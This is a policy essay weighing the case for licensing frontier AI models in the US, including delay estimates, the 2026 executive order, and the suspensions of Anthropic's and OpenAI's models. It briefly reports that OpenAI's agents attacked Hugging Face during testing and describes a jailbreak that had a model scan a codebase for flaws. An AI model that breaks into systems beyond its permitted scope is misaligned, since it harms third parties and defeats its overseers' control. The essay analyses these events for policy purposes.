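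Published standards would remove some of this uncertainty, and a time limit would remove more. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose requiring a licence for every frontier model, based on an independent audit. The audit would be treated as approved if the government did not act within a set time, as in American merger review, where companies can go ahead if a waiting period ends without government action. Developers would know the maximum wait, but an overworked agency would let dangerous models through.

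Some critics thought there was no hurry. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, cited two policy analysts who wanted to put rules aimed at generative AI on hold, because fears of earlier inventions such as the printing press and the phonograph had faded as people got used to them. He also cited a forecast that gave transformative general AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043, and wrote, "We have time." This view was easier to believe in July 2023 than after Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both events suggest that serious dangers can arrive long before the kind of AI the forecast describes, though neither disproves the forecast.

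The argument about China has had supporters in both parties. Cruz brought up the American lead when he asked Altman about prior approval in 2025. Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, warned that excessive regulation "would hand China the keys to the 21st century". According to TechCentral.ie, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, considers it a fundamental flaw that American models are closed, while many new Chinese ones have open weights that developers can build on. A licence that discouraged American companies from publishing weights would make the Chinese models more attractive.

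How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on whether developers need a licence before training a model or only before releasing it. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and a licence takes two months. If they need it only for release, and can train the next model while they wait, every release comes two months late and the lead in released products falls to six months. If they have to wait two months before each training run, the delays add up, and the lead is gone after four generations. The argument is therefore much stronger against licensing training than against licensing release.

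### Would a licence keep rivals out?

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that restricting who may build the best models "only benefits incumbents". That October, LeCun told the Financial Times that the companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. His employer, Meta, had its own interest in opposing licensing, which might have stopped it from publishing the weights of its Llama models.

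Licensing favours established companies even if the regulator treats every applicant alike. If the tests, lawyers and security needed for an application cost $20 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The established company can also keep selling its previous model while it waits for a decision. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have added another advantage by giving points for reputation and forecasting record, since a first-time applicant has neither.

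Howard expected the gap between companies with full access to the best models and everyone else to widen over time. Those companies can use the models to build better ones, while a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the current best. He thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He also listed the dangers that Kapoor and Narayanan saw in having only a handful of developers. A security flaw in one model would affect a large share of its users' systems at once, and a job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. The few developers would also influence public opinion by deciding what their models may say.

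Supporters of licensing objected to the attack on their motives. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. The accusation came up again in late 2025, when Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using fear to shut out open-source competitors, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had made a similar charge. Even if LeCun and Sacks were right about the motive, a rule may still be good when it suits the company proposing it.

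Elon Musk gave Ng a more useful answer when he said that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". A law can exempt startups, and most later proposals did. The Romney group's bill would have stated Congress's view that new requirements should not bar new entrants. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown, also exempts small companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, it covers a company only if it earns at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of compute to train.

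The effect of these exemptions will change as training gets cheaper. At the prices used earlier for Larch's model, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost about $35 million after four years and $17 million after six, so a compute threshold meant for giants would begin to apply to start-ups. Under a spending threshold, exempt companies could instead train larger models over time. At first $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, but four years later it buys 2.9 × 10^26, enough to train a model that only a giant could afford before. Both kinds of threshold therefore need regular adjustment. The Kill Switch Act would have the department update its definitions every year, while the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which favours exempting newcomers over keeping coverage broad.

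Exempting small companies doesn't fully answer the objection that licensing entrenches incumbents. A start-up loses its exemption just as it raises enough money to challenge OpenAI. And the more companies a law exempts, the more open it is to the opposite complaint, that it covers too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing "especially insufficient" if it covers only efforts above a certain scale of capabilities, as Altman proposed.

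### Open-weight models

Howard's essay began as a critical review of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A company can offer some assurance only by keeping the weights private and selling access through a restricted service, because anyone can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. A regulator that requires such assurance therefore in effect bans open weights.

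One opponent thought licensing would make people less safe. Criminals and governments would still get the best models, by stealing the weights, bribing an employee or spending the roughly $100 million that training cost in 2023, while the public would have only the restricted version. If the weights were open, far more experts could study the dangers and build defences. Brooks (2025) warns in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on digital services that they cannot inspect, adapt or control.

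Casado, a venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz, made a related argument in a statement to Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forum. He said open-source software is secure because thousands or even millions of people search it for flaws. He also claimed that the industry had solved the "black box" problem, meaning it could explain how models reach their answers. Liccardo, writing in 2026, still considered that problem unsolved and gave it as a reason testing is unreliable.

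The comparison with software overlooks users who don't want a flaw fixed. Most people will install a software company's repair, but if the flaw is that a model helps people make a biological weapon, those who want the weapon will keep the old copy. Howard's answer was to protect the laboratories and machines that such a person would need, which he considered a much smaller job than controlling the world's computers. He may be right, but those protections would have to be in place before the weights were released.

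thezvi agrees with Howard that published weights cannot meet the requirements of a serious permit system. He concludes that developers must not publish the weights of sufficiently dangerous models, while Howard concludes that governments should not set the requirements. Which of them is right depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and whether defenders could prevent it.

Howard also doubted that any government could enforce a limit on training, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers. If a million machines each contributed 10^13 useful operations a second, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. This estimate ignores the time needed to send data between homes, which is the hard part. A regulator would also easily notice an open appeal for a million volunteers. But Howard was right that strict enforcement against small, scattered groups would require intrusive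 monitoring of private computers.

### Chilson and the power of the state

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, attacked the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill in Reason. He was alarmed that, once the president had declared an emergency, the agency's head could seize or destroy a developer's hardware and software, have guards remove people from a site, and call in the FBI and federal marshals. He also objected to the agency's powers to conduct raids and open "proactive" investigations. Fines and fees would fund the agency, which would give it a reason to impose them.

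He also complained that the agency could tighten its rules more easily than loosen them. thezvi's reading of the draft supports this, since a court could weaken a stricter rule only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the agency's head had exceeded their authority.

Green-Lowe replied for the Center for AI Policy in a letter to the magazine. Chilson had written that open-source projects would have to identify all their users and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false and said that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. But a project exempt from fees could still have to track its users, and the draft scored applicants on their plans for tracing use. The letter did not address the raids, the funding or the limits on the courts.

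thezvi's review doesn't settle whether the agency's head could have acted alone in an emergency for six months, as Chilson said, or for two, as Green-Lowe replied. Even two months would be an extraordinary power for one official to hold over a whole industry.

thezvi asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, if not shut it down. He thought the government already had that power in practice. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Beier and MacCarthy say it relied on export controls, and they describe the result as a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". In August, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier developers and declined to publish it. A statute could therefore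 reduce arbitrary power by stating who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. It would have to close the other routes as well, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" in a comment quoted by thezvi. A prior restraint stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards, and American courts are especially hostile to it. If code and weights count as speech, a developer who needs a permit to publish them is in much the same position as an author who needs a censor's approval. Duffield's objection could be right about this bill even if, as thezvi complained, critics like him say the same about every bill.

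*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal paper on model licensing, concludes that the First Amendment may give algorithms and their outputs some protection, but that this "does not foreclose regulation". It also says that the government must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A company refused permission after training has a better claim to a hearing than one refused beforehand, because it has lost the use of something that may have cost it $1 billion, rather than just a plan. Duffield's objection is strongest against a ban on publishing code or weights, and much weaker against rules for guarding a data centre.

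### Liability, rules on uses and a referee

Most of these critics wanted some regulation. Howard preferred to hold people liable for the harm they do with AI, and to make them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure such as a chemical laboratory. The riskiest connections would need safety checks and audits before they were made. In January 2026, LeCun similarly told the CFA Institute (2026) that governments should leave research and development alone and regulate AI wherever its deployment may have a big effect on people's rights. IBM had asked for much the same in 2023.

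Howard argued that a model is a mathematical function that harms nobody until someone uses it, and that developing one therefore can't be harmful. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. A rule on uses could cover such tests, but it would then regulate part of development too.

Liability works well when the company can pay for the damage. If a company worth $50 billion takes a risk that could cause $1 trillion in damage, it can lose at most 5% of that amount. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the disasters that led people to propose licensing. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends adverse event reports and outside audits under government oversight, and warns that a single AI regulator would overlap with agencies that already have authority over AI.

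Liccardo's proposal of May 2026 would reward safer developers instead of stopping dangerous ones. CAISI, the government's testing body, would identify the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy. A developer whose model met them would be protected from liability under state law for that category. As developers improved, CAISI would raise the standard. A company that fell behind could still sell its model, but without the legal protection its competitors had.

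This plan would avoid almost all delay and give companies a reason to do better than a fixed minimum. However, Liccardo argues that regulation can't contain AI's risks, partly because tests of models are unreliable, yet CAISI would need tests to decide which models were safest. The industry's best practice might also be inadequate. If every developer had poor safeguards against biological weapons, the developer with the least poor safeguards would still earn the protection, and victims would lose their state-law claims against it.

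### Which objections apply to the 2026 bills?

The FRONTIER Act answers some of these objections better than others.

| Objection | How far it applies to the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Lost innovation | Slightly: developers can release models without approval, but an emergency order can halt training or release |
| Entrenchment | Partly: the largest developers have the most duties, but a growing rival takes them on too |
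| Open weights | Slightly: developers may publish weights without permission, unless an emergency order forbids it |
| State power | Strongly: the commerce secretary issues emergency orders and also decides the first challenge to them |
| Prior restraint | Partly: an emergency order could stop a developer from publishing weights |

The bill also puts private assessors inside the largest companies. They would have access to unredacted materials at any time, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That makes the audits harder to evade, but it also exposes valuable trade secrets to outsiders. Because assessors need a federal licence, officials who were slow to grant licences or favoured certain applicants could leave developers with few assessors to choose from.

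CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals had failed while more moderate ones became law. But the move to audits drew a new objection, because Congress offered developers protection from state rules in return. For that reason, Bullock opposed the Great American AI Act as written. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

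## How much delay would a licence cause?

The delay depends on how long a review takes and what the developer may do in the meantime. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer makes a new model every six months, one after another, and a government review takes three months.

If the developer needs a licence only for release, it can train the next model while the regulator examines the last one. Each model reaches the public three months late, but the developer still releases two a year. If it needs a licence before training and can do nothing useful while it waits, the cycle stretches from six months to nine, and it makes 1.33 models a year. The delay then grows by three months with each model, so the fourth is a year late.

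A review causes less delay if it overlaps with work the developer would do anyway. If the last two of the six months go to internal testing and the regulator runs its own tests at the same time, a three-month review adds only one month. A training review can also overlap if it covers only plans and security, because the developer can apply for its next run while still training the current model. In that case, a three-month review might add no delay.

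| Rule | First release | Fourth release | Models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Month 6 | Month 24 | 2 |
| Three-month release gate, two months of overlap | Month 7 | Month 25 | 2 |
| Three-month release gate, no overlap | Month 9 | Month 27 | 2 |
| Three-month training gate, no overlap | Month 9 | Month 36 | 1.33 |
| Both gates, 60 days each, no overlap | Month 10 | Month 34 | 1.5 |

If applications queue, a licence required only for release affects developers more like one required for training. If five developers each submit two models a year, and the agency has two teams that each take three months to review a model, the agency will receive ten applications a year but finish only eight. After one year, two models will be waiting and a new applicant will wait an extra three months. After two years, the extra wait will be six months. Each developer will release an average of 1.6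 models a year, even though nothing limits its training. A third team would raise the agency's capacity to twelve reviews a year and stop the queue from growing.

Refusals also lengthen the average delay. If a developer is refused after a three-month review, then needs four months to fix the fault and three more for a second review, it releases its model ten months late. If 68% of models passed the first time, as standard drug applications do at the FDA, and the rest passed on the second attempt, the average delay would be about 5.2 months. This average applies only if refused developers can find out what to fix. A refusal with no way to comply is an open-ended pause, so it can't be included in an average.

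### Applying this to the proposals

The last row of the table uses the 60-day deadlines in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which apply to one decision before training and another before deployment. The developer releases half a model fewer per year if it cannot apply early for permission to train, and the same number of models, each two months later, if it can. These figures assume that the agency meets its deadlines, though the draft bill itself expressed doubt that it would.

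The Romney group's bill would normally have caused no delay, because a developer would not have had to wait for the 90-day review to finish. But after a prohibition, a developer that sought a second review and then appealed could have waited 180 days, by which time its next model would have been ready. The FRONTIER Act would not normally cause a delay either. But if the commerce secretary issued a provisional emergency order and then a final one, a model could be off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to justify renewing the order.

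These periods are all shorter than a standard FDA review, which takes a median of 12 months, long enough to span two generations of models in the example.

Even a few months is a long delay at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that between February 2024 and June 2026 the median lead on its capability index lasted about seven weeks. A 90-day review lasts almost 13 weeks, so a company that had just built the best model, and was the only one that had to wait, would probably be overtaken before it got its licence. A 30-day review would be shorter than the median lead.

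If every leading developer waits equally long for a licence, the release dates all move back together and the companies stay in the same order. The order can change if the regulator spends 30 days on one company's model and 90 on another's, or if a competitor is foreign or exempt. Equal treatment may therefore matter more to the companies than speed. Epoch's figure also doesn't measure how much customers care which model leads, and a model that drops to second place on an index can still sell very well.

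### From 90 days to 30

In May 2026 the Trump administration nearly adopted a review as long as the one in the example. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI". The draft executive order that followed was much weaker. It would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it already ruled out compulsory licensing.

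The White House invited AI executives to the signing, then cancelled it after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which allows up to 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

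The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA and other agencies would measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify. Like the draft, the order states that it does not make licensing compulsory.

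CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases. He also understood the order to apply only to models with a marked jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to every new version of an existing model.

His claim about delay holds if the government's 30 days overlap with the developer's own final tests. But the order counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners, not to the public, and sets no limit on how long the model may be restricted to those partners. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days after the government first gets access.

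The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the final order's voluntary and phased approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Lennett's readers to expect officials to gain more ways to control how companies develop and use AI, including its content. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans.

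*White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, concluded that the order did not make approval compulsory but seemed intended to get a similar result through voluntary participation. Events over the next few weeks gave companies a strong reason to participate.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later, on 12 June, the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

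Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Quartz (2026), and could not separate its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no account to compare with Anthropic's.

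The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not protect the developer from an order three days after release. A regulator could have withdrawn a formal licence too, but the developer would at least have known what the licence allowed.

Nobody outside the government and Anthropic knows the directive's legal basis for certain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never before used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

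Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It thought no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier. In the calculation above, that would count as a refusal with no way to comply.

Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The order lasted 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month model cycle. The law firm Greenberg Traurig,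 in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check their users' nationality.

### OpenAI's 13-day wait

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. The administration asked it to begin with a small group of partners instead, and OpenAI agreed. Altman publicly called this "bad news". In a post quoted by teiss, he wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers."

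OpenAI's executives said that the voluntary framework promised in the June order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Fortune (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 had also not crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy. Under Sacks's account of the order, an upgrade from one version number to the next should not have needed a review, although Quartz reported that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5.

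The administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" on 8 July, and the company released the model widely the next day. Because Altman had said publicly that he was planning an open launch on 26 June, the 13-day wait is the clearest measurement available of a delay caused by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that he had hoped the wait would be about "a couple of weeks".

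### Is there already a licensing system?

Adam Conner describes a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare on 13 October. He points out that the administration had still not released its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and had made the full case there in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps amount to one, because the suspension of Fable was an implicit threat to any developer that turned down a later request.

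People other than Trump's political opponents have also made this complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, had called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's limited launch. A source cited by Tom's Hardware said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval.

A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report says that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use new models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

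The word "licence" fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Anthropic could not lawfully have kept serving foreign users after 12 June, and if Just Security is right about the statute, it lacked a licence in the literal sense. OpenAI would apparently have broken no law by launching on the planned date. But it had just seen a competitor lose its best models at 90 minutes' notice, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

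The administration finished the framework around 1 August and showed the text to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, at a meeting on 4 August. It did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working partly from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August says that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and give employees only limited access.

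That last condition could delay development as well as release. If a developer's researchers cannot freely use a new model for 30 days, they cannot use it to help build the next one. The government also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more realistic but allows less of the overlap that Sacks's argument depends on.

The classified part includes the level of ability at which the NSA designates a model as covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would share this threshold with developers "as appropriate". The framework itself is not classified, but the administration has chosen not to publish it. Outsiders also don't have the list of trusted partners, the name of whoever makes the final decision, or the text of the June letter to Anthropic.

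More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest laboratories because the government mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, as Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. This is a version of the entrenchment objection to licensing, except that a company can read a licensing statute before deciding whether to enter the market.

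A small developer might still benefit from the arrangement. If its model is open or well behind the frontier, it can release without waiting, while OpenAI spends 30 days in review. It is worse off only when it catches up to the frontier and has to meet rules that are new to it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through a government review after the framework was finished. Altman called the review a "productive process" in early September, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI had already chosen to slow the model's development in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Since that slowdown also delayed the model, nobody outside the company can say how many days the review added, if any.

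### How much can these cases say about a statute?

The two delays in June and July were shorter than the deadlines in the permit bills, but they are poor evidence that a statutory licence would be as quick. The administration was dealing with one or two models at a time, had the attention of senior officials, and did not have to write down its reasons or treat the next applicant the same way. A licensing agency would have a queue of applications, a written record to compile for each model, and lawyers on both sides, so its average review would probably take longer.

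Officials could also act quickly because they were answering a narrow question about hacking. The Center for AI Policy's permits covered a much wider range of dangers, and good tests for some of them are harder to find.

The cases are better evidence about uncertainty, which a count of days leaves out. Anthropic could not plan around an order that arrived after launch. By late June some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), although the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach. A statute with published criteria and a deadline could easily delay each model for longer and still cost companies less.

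Two interventions of under three weeks can hardly have reduced the United States' lead by much. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and GPT-5.6 went on general release nine days later. Also on 30 June, the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. Its warning would be more convincing if such interventions became routine or began to delay training.

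Neither intervention barred a company from training its next model, so neither is direct evidence of how much delay a licence to train would cause. The suspension did take two models away from Anthropic's foreign employees, which may have slowed some of its research. The developers' own training pauses are a better comparison. Anthropic put off its next main training run by at least six weeks, longer than the two government interventions combined, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. But a company chooses when its own pause starts and ends.

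Another Just Security article argues that the president could not have created a permit system by executive order without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. In June the administration instead got what it wanted by using a power over exports and making a request, neither of which required it to defend a general licensing scheme. An agency with authority under a statute would not need such workarounds, and could be slower and stricter as a result.

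Conner and Anthropic want Congress to authorize the government to restrict models, with safeguards against abuse. Conner asks for disclosure and access to the courts, and Anthropic asks for a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Those safeguards might have made the government explain itself in June, but they would not necessarily have brought Fable back sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act's rules for provisional orders, an 18-day suspension would have ended before most appeals could begin.
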